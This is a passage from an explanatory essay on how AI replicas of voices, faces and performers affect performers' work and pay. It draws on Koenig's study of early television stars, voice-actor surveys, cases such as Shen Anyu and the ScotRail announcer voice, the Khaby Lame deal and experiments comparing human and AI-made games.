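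Film and television actors won payments for the people who appeared in the work. The Screen Actors Guild, which later became part of SAG-AFTRA, obtained residuals for television reruns in the early 1950s, at first for a limited number of showings. Residuals for cinema films were harder to win because the studios refused to share the income from showing old films on television, a market nobody had considered when the actors signed their contracts. The Guild went on strike in 1960 and won residuals on films made from that year onwards, but gave up its claim to earlier films in return for a lump sum that helped to start a pension and health plan.

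Residuals pay an actor for each rerun, so she and the producer can agree on a price without guessing how many reruns there will be. Suppose an episode has a one in ten chance of becoming a hit that stations rerun 20 times, and the actor wants $50 for each rerun. The expected number of reruns is two, so a fair buyout would be $100. With that buyout, the producer would pay $100 for nothing if the episode flopped, and the actor would get $100 instead of $1,000 in residuals if it became a hit.

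An actor's bargaining position also weakens once filming ends, because the producer no longer needs her to show the episode. A newcomer who needs the job might accept almost any buyout, so a union contract that guarantees residuals protects her. Residuals also compensate her when a rerun fills a slot that might have given her new work. An actor who was not in the rerun but would have appeared in a new programme gets nothing.

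Musicians had similar protections in a few cases. Under the 1944 contracts, a company that rebroadcast a recorded programme had to pay the standard wage again to the musicians who had made it. In 1951 the union went further, allowing a network to show a recording of a live television programme only once in any city that had missed the original, and only within 60 days.

### Television's local stars

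The most direct test of Rosen's model comes from the early years of American television. Stations then broadcast mainly live and had to film near their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience while entertainers elsewhere kept the audiences they had. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the gradual spread of stations to measure how larger audiences affected entertainers' pay.

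The comparison would be misleading if stations had opened wherever entertainers were about to prosper anyway. The government reduced this risk by basing the order of launches on fixed characteristics such as population. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. This accidentally created a control group of places that had been next in line for a station and were much like those that had just received one.

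Koenig collected records of the launches and blocked applications, and combined them with census data from 1940 to 1970. The data cover actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared the change in entertainers' pay after a station launched in a market with the change over the same years in markets without one.

Before television, successful entertainers typically played to a few hundred people at a time. Koenig estimated in a February 2021 draft that a local television station nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers, but this figure isn't in the published abstract. The published study reports that a station's launch doubled the share of local entertainers whose pay put them in the top 1% of all American earners.

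In Koenig's December 2021 draft, the share of entertainers in the top 1% of American wages rose by about four percentage points, from about 4%. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew by about half, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and more entertainers were on low pay.

Total employment among entertainers fell by roughly 13% in places that could receive a television signal, including places that produced no programmes. That employment fell is more certain than how much it fell, since the margin of error in the December draft runs from a loss of about 1% to a loss of more than 20%.

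Several checks suggest that television caused these changes. Top pay did not jump in places where the government had blocked a station, or among doctors, engineers and managers in places that got one. Few entertainers moved in search of television work. Television mostly multiplied the earnings of people who were already successful. Koenig traced 59 television stars of 1949 back to the 1940 census and found that about 60% had already been among the best-paid tenth of workers.

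Stars gained only where stations had to compete for them. In the December draft, top incomes rose sharply in places with several stations but barely rose in places with one, including those where the licensing freeze had kept out a second. The February draft estimated that stars received about a fifth of the extra revenue from larger audiences. That makes the audiobook example, in which the star kept the whole fee, look optimistic.

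The local stars did not last, because after the videotape recorder was invented in 1956, stations could show programmes made elsewhere, and production moved to a few national centres. By 1970, places with early stations no longer had an unusually large share of top-earning entertainers. One of Koenig's examples is Korla Pandit, an organist in a jewelled turban who became a favourite on a Los Angeles station. He tried and failed to become a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping-mall openings. Live television had given him a bigger audience than any theatre could, but videotape exposed him to competition from the whole country.

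### New work without a new session

Replicas are likely to cause a similar pattern of losses. Theatre musicians and small-town entertainers lost work because audiences could hear or watch somebody else, and owning a recording of themselves would not have helped most of them. A fund like Petrillo's can pay these performers, as some current proposals for an AI levy would, but a small fee on each copy won't make employers hire them again.

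Top incomes may not grow this way in every kind of work. Rosen's condition that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent holds in comedy, as Koenig said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). But a less talented narrator may be an adequate substitute in a safety video.

Television stars also still had to turn up for every new show, so Koenig's results only show what happens when each performance reaches more people. If one person could give any number of new performances at the same time, there would probably be even less work for everyone below the top.

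The musicians' union had power because record companies needed new sessions. By the second ban, in 1948, the large companies had stockpiled enough music to last several years and could release almost anything except new hits. A company with good replicas of its artists could release new hits too. Performers who want to bargain by refusing to work therefore have to do so before they hand over the replica, or secure a contract that forbids its use during a strike.

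Residuals are also harder to apply to replicas. A television contract could base them on how often a station showed an episode, but the parties to a replica contract first have to agree on what to count, such as lines of dialogue, minutes of speech or days of work saved.

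## How much work have performers lost to replicas so far?

Nobody seems to have counted the jobs performers have lost to replicas the way Koenig counted those entertainers lost to television. In the most recent large survey, conducted in early 2026, 21% of the US voice actors who responded said they had lost work to AI voices. Such figures rarely show whose voice was used instead.

The strongest evidence comes from studies of freelancers that isolate the effect of AI, but they cover work such as writing, not performing. Audiobook sales figures are the next strongest. Surveys of voice actors are weaker because respondents are self-selected and the surveys are run by organisations with a stake in the subject. The evidence on dubbing, radio, modelling and background acting is little more than individual cases and predictions.

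### Freelancers outside the performing arts

Researchers writing for Brookings, an American think tank, compared freelancers on an online platform who worked in occupations more exposed to the AI tools released in 2022 with those in less exposed occupations. A general slump in freelance work would affect both groups, so a gap that opens between them after the release suggests that AI is the cause. The more exposed freelancers ended up with 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, which implies that they earned about 3% less per contract.

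The losses were especially large among experienced freelancers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that high-quality workers also had losses, although some of those estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. Cheap competition also cut what the star could charge in the audiobook example.

These percentages are only a rough guide for performers because the tools were chatbots and image generators, not copies of particular people. They were also much less capable than current models. A 2022 chatbot could do part of a copywriter's job, whereas a good voice clone can record a whole script.

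### Voice-over

Voice-over artists, often freelancers, record material such as advertisements, company videos and phone menus. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American group that campaigns for legal protection against AI copying, has surveyed the profession two years running. NAVA (2025) reported that nearly 15% of respondents had lost work to synthetic voices. *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (NAVA, 2026) gives the figure as 21%, although its headline repeats the older number.

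A rise of six points would be too large to put down to chance if NAVA had drawn both samples at random, but it gathered the 1,379 responses for *The State of Voiceover* (2026) through social media, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own list of about 4,000 contacts. The survey may overstate losses, because people who have lost work have more reason to answer it. It may also understate them, because a voice actor may never hear about a job that a client gave straight to a machine, and people who have left the profession probably won't respond. It is unclear which error is larger.

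The 21% also doesn't measure how much work each person lost, since someone who lost one phone menu recording counts the same as someone whose career was ruined. And if respondents counted losses from any past year, the share would tend to rise even if AI took the same number of jobs every year. 3DM's *AI正在抢走配音演员的饭碗！曝21%从业者已失业* (2026), an article on a Chinese games site, wrongly reported in its headline that 21% of voice actors were already unemployed.

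NAVA also asked how people found out. Some had been told by the client that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, which fits any of the three routes to displacement. Others stopped hearing from a client, who might have switched to AI or run out of money. A third group heard a synthetic version of their own voice somewhere, and only they can be confident that a replica of them was in use.

A voice-over booking service asked artists about income instead in a British survey, the *State of the Industry Report 2025*. About 65% of respondents had earned less than the year before (36% significantly less and 29% slightly less), while nearly 25% had earned more. In the previous survey, close to three quarters had reported a fall and 13% a rise, so conditions may be improving for those still in the business. The report gives no sample size, and the service sells human voice-overs, so it has a stake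 in how healthy the trade looks.

Besides AI, some respondents blamed the lost work on an overcrowded market, formulaic performances and websites that sell cheap recordings. When asked for their main worry about AI, 55% named the shrinking of the creative industries as a whole and 17% chose cloning without permission. They seem to fear losing work to AI voices in general more than to copies of their own.

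AI has also created some voice work. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes an advertisement for a technology company's AI project that offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours of recording. A national advertising campaign for a big brand might pay $6,000, so the top fee is worth about 13 of them. A performer who expected the resulting system to cost her more than the fee in lost work would gain by refusing only if the company couldn't find somebody else to accept.

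Victoria Lynn Carroll, a voice-over artist with ten years of full-time experience, did accept. She recorded for about a day for each of two licensed clones and now earns over $4,500 a month from them, according to Royle (2026), in *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice*. Carroll gets a commission whenever somebody uses one of her voices to hear an AI app's answer. She had been getting fewer bookings, which she blames on AI, and says the clones have made up for the loss. No client would hire a person to read out each chatbot reply, so this income probably takes little work from other voice actors. This is one success story, and Royle warns that people without Carroll's experience should expect to earn much less. In the British survey, only 3% saw cloning as an easy source of passive income, down from about 10% a year earlier.

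### Voice actors replaced by their own copies

Shen Anyu, a 31-year-old narrator from Xuzhou in eastern China, built a career reading scripts for short videos about films and science. Lai and Zhang (2026) report in *AI“偷”走我的声音* that he started around 2020 at two or three yuan per 100 characters of script and later earned about ten. His income reached around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) a month, and 30,000 yuan in busy months, according to Sixth Tone's *The Chinese Voice Actor Forced to Prove He's Human* (2026).

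In November 2023, a friend sent the voice actor Shen Anyu a video whose narrator sounded like him but slightly mechanical. The copies soon improved until his parents could not tell them from his own voice. By 2024, people he had worked with had stopped hiring him and were using AI instead. Sina's *32岁上海配音员沈安宇日工作12小时，收入却缩水80%，AI时代配音从业者该何去何从？* (2026) puts his income at a fifth of its peak, although he still works at least ten hours a day. If the peak was 30,000 yuan, he would now earn about 6,000. The figure should be treated with caution because the article gives a different age and city for him than those reported elsewhere.

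A platform offered Shen a single payment for the right to use his voice. He was tempted, but he refused because his wife objected and he decided that selling would leave him with no work as a human narrator. People could still clone his voice from videos already online, and they did. Since 2025, platforms have started labeling his genuine recordings as synthetic because of the clones, which can reduce his clients' audiences. By July 2026 he had filmed himself five times to prove he was human. He was also preparing a lawsuit against a platform that offered a voice model that sounded much like him.

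Shen's case is the best-documented example of someone losing regular income to copies of himself, though some of his former clients may have switched to AI voices that sound nothing like him.

The Scottish voice-over artist Gayanne Potter's loss is harder to measure. In 2021 she made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells synthetic voices. She says she was told they were for accessibility and e-learning software, according to the BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*. Two years later a friend sent her a link to the company's website, where she found a synthetic Scottish voice called "Iona" and was certain it was hers.

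The train operator ScotRail first tried Iona in July 2024, according to the BBC's *'Give it time'*, and by 2025 was using it on some routes in place of recordings by human announcers. Gayanne Potter called it a "robotic version" of herself, asked ScotRail to remove it and offered to record the announcements in person. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reported that Sky News had seen messages in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure her agents that it would never sell the recordings to anybody else. ReadSpeaker replied that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to use the synthesised voice for businesses. The BBC does not give her fee. Two American voice actors make a similar complaint about their recordings in the lawsuit *Lehrman v. Lovo*.

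ScotRail first said that the dispute was between Potter and ReadSpeaker, but later agreed to drop the voice, according to the BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*. The replacement is also an AI voice, based on that of ScotRail employee Vannessa Sloan, according to *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025). Sloan works in the customer information team and was one of eight colleagues who recorded samples, according to RailUK's *ScotRail launches new voice announcements on Class 380 trains*. The new voice went into service on 10 December 2025. ReadSpeaker also helped create it, and ScotRail planned to extend it to more trains in 2026, according to Rail Technology Magazine.

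The change addressed Potter's complaint about consent, but it did not give the work to her or any other professional. She does not appear to have been ScotRail's announcer before Iona, so her replica took a job she might have been given. The human announcers whose recordings Iona replaced were displaced by a replica of someone else, and would have been even if Potter had agreed to everything.

A third case is simpler, but the evidence for it is thinner. The Chinese voice actor Mu Xueting said she narrated the first three episodes of a project for Amazon China, and that a clone of her voice was used for later ones without her consent. The episodes were removed, according to the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Sparks Legal Dispute in Amazon China Project* (2025), an AI-written summary of news reports. If her account is right, a replica replaced her partway through the job.

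### Audiobook narration

Audiobook market data cover sales, not narrators' work. American audiobook revenue grew by 9% in 2025 to $2.43 billion, and publishers reported more than 750,000 active titles, up 43% (Price, 2026, *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion*). These figures imply that revenue per title fell by about 24%, from roughly $4,250 to $3,240.

The publishing analyst Jane Friedman reports that AI narration accounted for 0.03% of audiobook sales revenue in 2025, which would be about $730,000. Only 16% of audiobook listeners had ever tried it. The retailer Audible has announced more than 50 million minutes of listening to AI narration, equal to about 83,000 complete plays of a ten-hour book, which is also small compared with the whole market.

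A columnist for Self-Publishing Advice finds the 0.03% figure hard to believe and suspects that AI tools explain much of the growth in titles. If AI tools had narrated 100,000 titles, the figure would mean that each earned about $7 on average in the year, which is possible if most of them hardly sell. The survey may also miss many self-published books because it relies on figures from publishers.

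A small share of revenue does not rule out a larger loss of work. A narrator paid per recording earns as much from a book that sells 50 copies as from one that sells 50,000. To measure displacement, researchers would need to know how many new titles people narrated each year and how much they were paid. Total sales and the number of active titles do not show this.

Much AI narration may not replace a human narrator. Only about one million of the roughly 150 million books in print exist as audio, according to a sponsored article in Publishers Weekly (2025). Audible presents its AI tools as a way to record books that might otherwise never become audiobooks. Audible has an interest in saying so, and the argument does not apply to books whose publishers would have hired a narrator but now use AI instead.

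Audible's tools could displace narrators in three ways. In November 2023 it began offering self-published authors its own machine voices, called Virtual Voices, according to Literary Hub's *Why AI Narrators Will Never Be Able to Tell a Real Human*. These voices work like synthetic performers for listeners who don't recognise anyone in them. Audible has also tested a service that lets narrators license replicas of their own voices. A replica might read a book that the narrator would otherwise have read herself, or one that another narrator would have read.

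Producers have saved less than AI companies promise. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) describes a white paper for the Frankfurt Book Fair based on responses from 85 people at production studios, publishers and audio platforms around the world. Of these, 85% used AI somewhere in production, but only 17% used it in more than six stages of the work. Vendors promised to cut costs by 85–95%, while respondents reported savings of 20% in the second year of use and 50% in the third. They also said that AI worked alongside people and did not replace them. Managers have reason to say this, but half of the obstacles they named to using more AI were limits set by authors, agents and publishers, so narrators' work may depend partly on other people's contracts.

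### Dubbing and radio

Dubbing actors could lose the most work to replicas of other performers. An Italian actor normally voices a foreign film star's lines for Italian audiences, but can now lose that job to software that translates the lines and speaks them in a copy of the star's voice. Audible has announced a similar tool for audiobooks, which will translate English narration into Spanish, French, Italian and German while keeping the narrator's voice, according to Publishers Weekly (2025).

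There is little evidence of how often performers lose work to replicas. *A.I. firms are trying to replace voice actors* (Mollman, 2023) described AI companies hiring voice actors to help build the systems. More recently, 3DM reported that the Brazilian dubbing actor Fábio Azevedo feared losing his work to an AI voice trained on his own. It also quoted industry representatives as saying that dubbing orders have fallen. The representatives give no figures and do not separate work lost to AI from work lost because there was less to dub.

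In RadioToday's *Views from the studio… Artificial voices in a human world* (2026), the British voice-over artist and former presenter Greg Marston writes that his line of business is threatened with extinction, though perhaps not soon. This is a prediction from someone with a personal stake, and he gives no count of lost shows or bookings. A station could replace a presenter with a clone of that presenter, a clone of a better-known one, or an invented voice, so a count of cancelled shows alone would not show which kind of replacement was used.

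### Modelling and background acting

In 2025 the clothing company H&M announced digital copies of 30 real models for use in its marketing. Unlike Potter, these models agreed to this use. An article on the technology site Stuff says they will receive "fair compensation", including further payments when H&M uses the copies, and will keep some rights over how the company uses the copies. The article gives no sums, so it doesn't show whether the models will earn more or less than before.

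A model can lose income even if she is paid whenever a client uses her replica. Suppose she used to work ten days a year for a client at $1,000 a day, and her replica now replaces all ten days and earns her $300 for each. She loses $7,000 a year unless she finds other work for those days or licenses the replica to other clients. The photographer and others who worked on the shoots also lose ten days of work, and they have no replica to license.

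Models outside the 30 have even less protection. They could lose work to other people's replicas, because the same 30 faces could appear in many more pictures and, according to the article, copying will favour models who are already well known. Synthetic models are a further threat. The virtual model Shudu has more than 237,000 Instagram followers and has worked with Balmain and Louis Vuitton. Neither example includes a count of the bookings human models lost.

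There is even less evidence on background actors, who fill out crowds and street scenes. A studio could scan 50 extras and reuse the scans, so that some extras lose work to their own replicas. It could also invent a crowd, in which case all the extras lose work to synthetic performers. To measure the loss, a study would need to count paid days of background work on each production and compare productions that used AI crowds with similar ones that did not.

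Named actors have started to license themselves. The Chinese streaming company iQIYI said that more than 100 performers had joined a database from which producers can choose actors for AI projects, according to City News Service's *iQIYI's AI Actor Database Sparks Debate as Over 100 Artists Sign Up*. Tilly Norwood's creators said that talent agencies were discussing whether to represent her, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. Both announcements came from companies promoting a product, and neither shows that a human actor lost a role.

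### Separating AI from other causes

Film and television production has fallen since 2023, the year of the Hollywood strikes, and AI voices became good enough to use at about the same time. Screen actors and extras would have lost work in those years even without AI. Some jobs have also moved abroad, and NAVA's *Policy Support* asks members to back a federal incentive to return film and television work to the United States.

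Performers' pay was low and unstable long before AI replicas. Wolters Kluwer's *Performers' rights in the age of generative AI* describes take-it-or-leave-it standard contracts and the growing use of buyouts, particularly by streaming services. A performer whose old work no longer brings in residuals can earn less even if she is hired as often as before. The article presents AI as speeding up these older problems.

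A drop in production cannot explain every loss, because it should have little effect on company training videos or phone menus, and audiobook sales are growing. If audiobook narrators lost bookings while publishers wanted more and more new titles with human-quality narration, AI would be a much more likely cause than it is for film extras.

Counting both projects and human bookings would help to separate work lost to falling production from work lost because clients hired people for a smaller share of projects. Suppose clients make 1,000 training videos a year and hire people to narrate 900 of them. Two years later, they make 800 and hire people for 600. If they had still hired people for 90% of the videos, they would have filled 720 jobs. The drop in production therefore accounts for 180 of the 300 lost jobs, and the switch away from human narrators for the other 120.

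Even this calculation can mislead. If AI lowers the price of narration enough that clients make 400 extra videos they would never have paid a person to narrate, the human share falls to half, even though nobody lost work because of those videos. Researchers would need to find out, perhaps from clients' past budgets, which projects would have gone ahead without AI.

Online marketplaces for voice actors could help measure how much work performers have lost to replicas, because they record each job offered, the fee and whether anyone was hired. Records from union pension and health plans could also help, since employers pay into these plans for jobs under union contracts. Ideally, researchers would track the same performers from before 2022, including those who later left the profession, and record whether each lost job went to a copy of the performer, a copy of somebody else or an invented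 voice.

They would also need something like the licensing freeze that let Koenig isolate the effect of television. AI narration reached different platforms at different times. Audible opened to it in November 2023. In April 2025, Spotify announced a deal with the voice company ElevenLabs that lets self-published authors convert their books to audio automatically. Support for new languages usually comes later. If narrators' bookings in each language fell soon after the tools became available in that language, and not before, a general slump would be a poor explanation for the decline.

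## Do famous people gain from their replicas, and do audiences accept them?

Going by the audiobook example, the best-known people should gain most from being copied. Celebrities have announced plenty of replica deals, but very few have published figures for what a replica has earned. The deal that attracted most attention, for the TikTok comedian Khaby Lame, had apparently not closed three months after the buyer announced that it had. Audience research is more informative about people who are not famous than about celebrities. In the best experiment so far, buyers paid no more for a product when they learned that a human stranger had designed it.

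Income among top online creators was already becoming more concentrated, regardless of replicas. Forbes put the combined earnings of the 50 leading creators at $1.02 billion in its 2026 ranking, up from $853 million a year earlier, according to Tubefilter's *Forbes’ latest top 50 creators list has arrived* (2026). The YouTuber MrBeast accounted for $300 million of that, up from $85 million in the previous ranking, according to Dexerto's *MrBeast, Jake Paul & Charli D’Amelio top list of 2025’s highest-earning creators*. Combined earnings for the other 49 places fell from about $768 million to $720 million. MrBeast's businesses include chocolate, toys and a television show, none of which requires a replica. If celebrity incomes keep rising as replicas spread, that alone won't show that replicas caused the increase.

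### The Khaby Lame deal

Khaby Lame, a Senegalese-Italian comedian in his mid-twenties, has more than 160 million followers on TikTok, where he became famous for short comedies in which he never speaks. On January 11, 2026, Rich Sparkle Holdings, a small Hong Kong firm that printed financial documents such as share prospectuses, announced that it had bought Step Distinctive, which manages his brand and commercial work (*ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported the price as $975 million, all in shares.

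The deal covered Lame's livestream sales, his TikTok shop, endorsements and advertising. He also authorised an AI replica, which the companies called a digital twin, based on his face, voice and behaviour. It would sell goods in many languages and while he slept. A Chinese livestream-shopping company, Anhui Xiaoheiyang, would run the whole operation for 36 months, starting with the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Since the price covered all of this together, it would not have shown what the replica was worth even if the sale had gone through.

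Lame is also an odd choice for a multilingual replica, because he gained fans in so many countries through comedy that needs no translation. A replica that talks for hours to sell products would offer those fans something quite different from what they followed him for.

Rich Sparkle was to pay entirely in stock, issuing 75 million new shares, which the parties priced at $13 each, to Step Distinctive's six shareholders. According to Techpoint Africa's *The Khaby Lame deal explained*, Lame owned 5% of Step Distinctive directly and 95% of another company that held 44%, which gave him about 47% in all. At $13 a share, his portion would have been worth about $456 million. Forbes had estimated his earnings at $20 million in its 2025 ranking, so the deal valued his stake at almost 23 years of that income.

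The value of the shares depended mostly on how much Lame's shop and replica would earn. In the days after the announcement the shares reached $150, which valued Rich Sparkle at $1.8 billion, according to TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out*. Those figures imply that only about 12 million shares existed. Issuing 75 million more to the sellers would have given them roughly 85% of the combined company. Its only substantial business would have been the one they had just sold to it.

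Rich Sparkle justified the price by forecasting that Lame's following could generate more than $4 billion in sales a year. It counted 360 million followers across all platforms, so anyone who follows him on two platforms counts twice. Even with that count, each follower would have to spend about $11 a year. Income would also be much smaller than sales, because the seller has to pay for the goods, delivery and returns. Scott Sutton, who runs the influencer-marketing company Later, told TheWrap that the forecast was not based on any tangible existing revenue.

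The deal then stalled. It required an independent valuation of Step Distinctive at $900 million or more, along with further checks and approvals. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok star Khaby Lame’s $975M merger deal with Rich Sparkle Holdings* (2026), a January filing stated that the agreement would lapse if the parties had not met its conditions by February 28. A March 31 filing still described the sale as conditional. Rich Sparkle's shares closed at $8.69 on March 19, according to Benzinga's *Rich Sparkle Holdings Files Prospectus For Resale Of 3,751,755 Shares* (2026), and had fallen to $8.52 when TheWrap reported on the deal about three months after its announcement. By then, several large American brokers had blocked or restricted trading in the shares, Lame had removed Rich Sparkle's stock symbol from his social media profiles, and no filing showed that his company had received its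 shares.

Some of the finance and media executives TheWrap interviewed compared the affair to a pump-and-dump, a fraud in which insiders talk up a share and sell before its price collapses. Neither Rich Sparkle nor Lame's representatives answered TheWrap's questions, and two interviewees doubted that Lame knew of any such scheme. Lame would have struggled to cash in his shares even if he had received them at the peak. Celebrity Net Worth had warned that so few shares traded each day that any large sale by him would crash the price.

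None of this coverage mentions any sales by the replica, so neither the collapse nor the $975 million shows whether Lame's fans would buy from it.

### Replicas that sell, speak and act

In June 2025, AI avatars of the entrepreneur and livestream host Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold goods in a broadcast of more than six hours on a shopping platform owned by Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu reported sales of 55 million yuan, or about $7.7 million. It also said shoppers ordered more in several main product categories than when Luo appeared there in person a month earlier.

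This result is promising for Luo, but Baidu supplied the avatars and had reason to publicise a success. The avatars were on air longer than Luo had been, and some viewers probably tuned in because the broadcast was a novelty. The 55 million yuan is what shoppers spent, not what Luo earned. A fair test would switch between the avatar and the live host at random, keep the products, discounts and hours the same, and continue until the novelty wore off.

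Other celebrities have used replicas mainly at times when they could not appear themselves. The American streamer IShowSpeed used an avatar chatbot to keep talking to his audience during round-the-clock broadcasts, according to TheWrap. A replica used this way takes no work from its original unless fans start watching the avatar instead of the live show. A replica that sells things all day is more likely to compete with its original, because followers have limited time and money to spend on one person.

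These rights are hard to price. A buyer of Justin Bieber's songs can look at years of royalties, but nobody has comparable records for a celebrity's avatar or cloned voice. Michael Caine's 2025 agreement to license his voice to ElevenLabs showed that he was willing to sell and that the company wanted his name, but not how many people would pay to hear the clone. One of the few disclosed replica incomes is the $4,500 a month that Victoria Lynn Carroll earns from her two voice clones, and most of her listeners could not name her.

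The 2016 Star Wars film *Rogue One* recreated Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, by laying a computer-generated face over a living actor's. It took more than $1 billion at the box office, but the previous Star Wars film had taken about twice as much without recreating anyone, so ticket sales can't show what Cushing's face was worth. The plan to cast James Dean in *Finding Jack* shows only that the producers thought his name would attract attention.

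Unlike a living performer, a dead star has no bookings to lose to a replica, so the heirs might accept a low fee. Whether anyone needs their permission depends on where they live. Living actors who might have played a replica's part lose the work either way. If replicas of the dead become good enough, actors trying to become famous will compete with past stars as well as living ones. The number of available stars will grow every year, and in Rosen's model each additional star of equal appeal reduces what the others can charge.

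### An experiment with human and AI designers

Performers often hope that audiences will pay more for the real person than for a replica. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested a general version of this idea by building a small market for computer games, with 1,025 American participants across three studies. They asked whether people design better games than AI does and whether buyers prefer human-designed games regardless of quality.

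In the first study, 296 people designed games and then bought one another's. Each designer started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and described improvements to an AI agent that wrote the code. After testing the result, the designer could ask for more changes, up to three rounds in all. For the competing games, the researchers gave another AI model one standard instruction to make the plain game more creative, engaging and fun. Its single paragraph of ideas went to the same coding agent. This model could not test or revise its game, which put it at a disadvantage.

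Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the redesigned game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. A computer then drew a random price. Buyers whose limit was above that price paid it and played the redesigned game, and the rest played the plain one for free. Buyers did best by stating their true limit, because a lower one could make them miss a game they wanted and a higher one could make them pay more than the game was worth to them. Human designers received the amount their buyer stated, so they had a reason to please buyers.

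Buyers offered an average of 37 cents for the human designs and 47 cents for the AI ones. The second study included 180 people with creative jobs, 51 of whom made video games for a living. In the third study, 549 new buyers valued games by these professionals, the earlier amateurs and AI. They valued the professionals' games more than the amateurs' but less than the AI's. They also rated the AI games as more fun, more polished and more creative.

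The result at the top of the market matters most for the superstar theory, because a star's income depends on her lead over the next-best alternative. Conlon and Schwardmann found no small group of brilliant human-made games that the AI model could not match, although hundreds of different people made games and the one model was given the same instruction every time. However, they recruited their professionals through a survey website, where the world's best game designers probably don't look for work.

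The designers had expected to win. Before seeing what the AI could do, amateurs predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's paragraph of ideas, before playing the game. A similarly overconfident performer might sell her replica too cheaply because she expects it to take little of her work.

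Watching the AI work also helped designers make games that buyers rated as more creative and polished, although buyers did not offer significantly more for them. The designers became slightly less proud of their games. That is a loss, because about 81% of designers had been at least moderately proud of what they made, and most had been willing to pay for the chance to design a game.

### Telling buyers who made the game

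Conlon and Schwardmann told only some buyers which games a person had designed. If buyers value human work for its own sake, the AI's lead should shrink once they know. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games when they weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were, a difference well within the range of chance. In the third study, some buyers also learned that their money would go to the human designer, which made no difference either.

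Without labels, buyers could not tell whether a human or an AI had designed a game. They gave AI games a 59% chance of being human work and human games a 58% chance. Buyers who saw the labels did notice them, since they correctly recalled who had designed 93% of the games.

The experiment can't rule out a small premium for human work, because the published figures imply a margin of error of about six cents either way on the effect of the label. But even with the labels, buyers paid more for the AI games. This is stronger evidence than an opinion poll in which people say they prefer human work, because these buyers were spending their own bonus money.

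Human designers also used the AI coding agent, and the labels disclosed this, so buyers were not choosing between handmade and automated work. Conlon and Schwardmann note that people ordinarily value human work more when they see the effort behind it, so buyers might have valued a game more if a person had coded it line by line. Buyers also spent only about a minute with each game and knew nothing about its designer.

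Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books, and do not rule out that buyers would pay more for work by someone they felt they knew. Their AI did not imitate a particular person, so the experiment most closely resembles losing work to a synthetic performer. It suggests that a "human-made" label would not prevent the loss of many bookings for an ordinary narrator of training videos, but it is much weaker evidence about a narrator whose fans choose audiobooks because she reads them.

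### Copying a novelist's style

Books are one of the superstar markets Conlon and Schwardmann had in mind, and the evidence on quality also favours AI in that market. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers preferred the writing of models trained on a single author's books to that of human imitators. The margin was wider among general readers, who buy most books, than among readers with professional training.

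That experiment compared the AI with imitators, not with the original authors, so it didn't test whether readers would prefer a replica of a novelist to the novelist. The AI most directly threatens writers paid to sound like somebody else, such as ghostwriters or those who continue a popular series after its author has died. The experiment also used unsigned passages, whereas novels are sold with a name on the cover.

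A famous name could protect a novelist's sales even if the replica wrote just as well. But the replica would be so cheap that publishing imitations would be profitable even if nearly all her readers insisted on books she wrote herself. If an imitation novel earned $3 a copy, 27 sales would cover the $81 that Chakrabarty and colleagues spent on a typical author, although editing the text into a publishable book would cost more. A hundred such books might take a noticeable share of her sales or make her own books harder to find.

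### Fame, quality and personal contact

Doing better work than a replica is the weakest protection against being displaced by it. Many listeners already accept cloned voices as human, professional designers lost to an AI that could not test its own games, and copies of Shen Anyu's voice were good enough for clients who had once paid him. A person who is clearly better than today's replicas can charge more, but that advantage shrinks with each new model.

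Fame is harder to copy without permission, at least openly. A synthetic narrator cannot use a film star's name without a licence, and if Adler is right about fame, a cheaper stranger won't replace her. But a licensed replica can use her name too. Readers have long bought ghostwritten celebrity memoirs, which suggests that a name can sell a product even when its owner did little of the work. Fame therefore protects whoever controls the replica from cheaper competitors. The star might receive a large licence fee but get fewer days of paid work, and if she has sold the rights for a single payment, the later income goes to somebody else.

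A replica cannot give a fan the personal contact of meeting a singer. Justin Miclat, who manages livestreamers, told TheWrap that he did not expect digital twins to replace daily streamers, at least in the short term. He has an interest in that being true, and Luo's broadcast suggests that shoppers may not mind a replica. Someone buying a discounted rice cooker probably cares less about who is talking than someone asking a favourite streamer for advice. No field study seems to have compared a known host with their own disclosed replica both in selling products and in giving advice.

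Contact also loses value if buyers can't verify it. Suppose fans would pay $30 for a birthday message that an actor records himself and $10 for one from his replica. If they can't tell which they are getting and believe half the messages are replicas, they will pay no more than $20. An actor who won't record a message for less than $25 will then stop, and once fans realise that only replicas are left, the price will fall to $10. With reliable labels, he could charge $30 for his own recordings. So disclosure could be worth a good deal to people whose audience wants them in particular, even though it didn't help the unknown game designers.

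Even then, personal contact protects the actor's price more than his total income. If each message takes ten minutes, he can record six an hour and earn $180. His replica could sell thousands in the same hour, and at $10 each, 19 sales would bring in more than he earns.

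## What happens when an expert's or employee's skill is copied?

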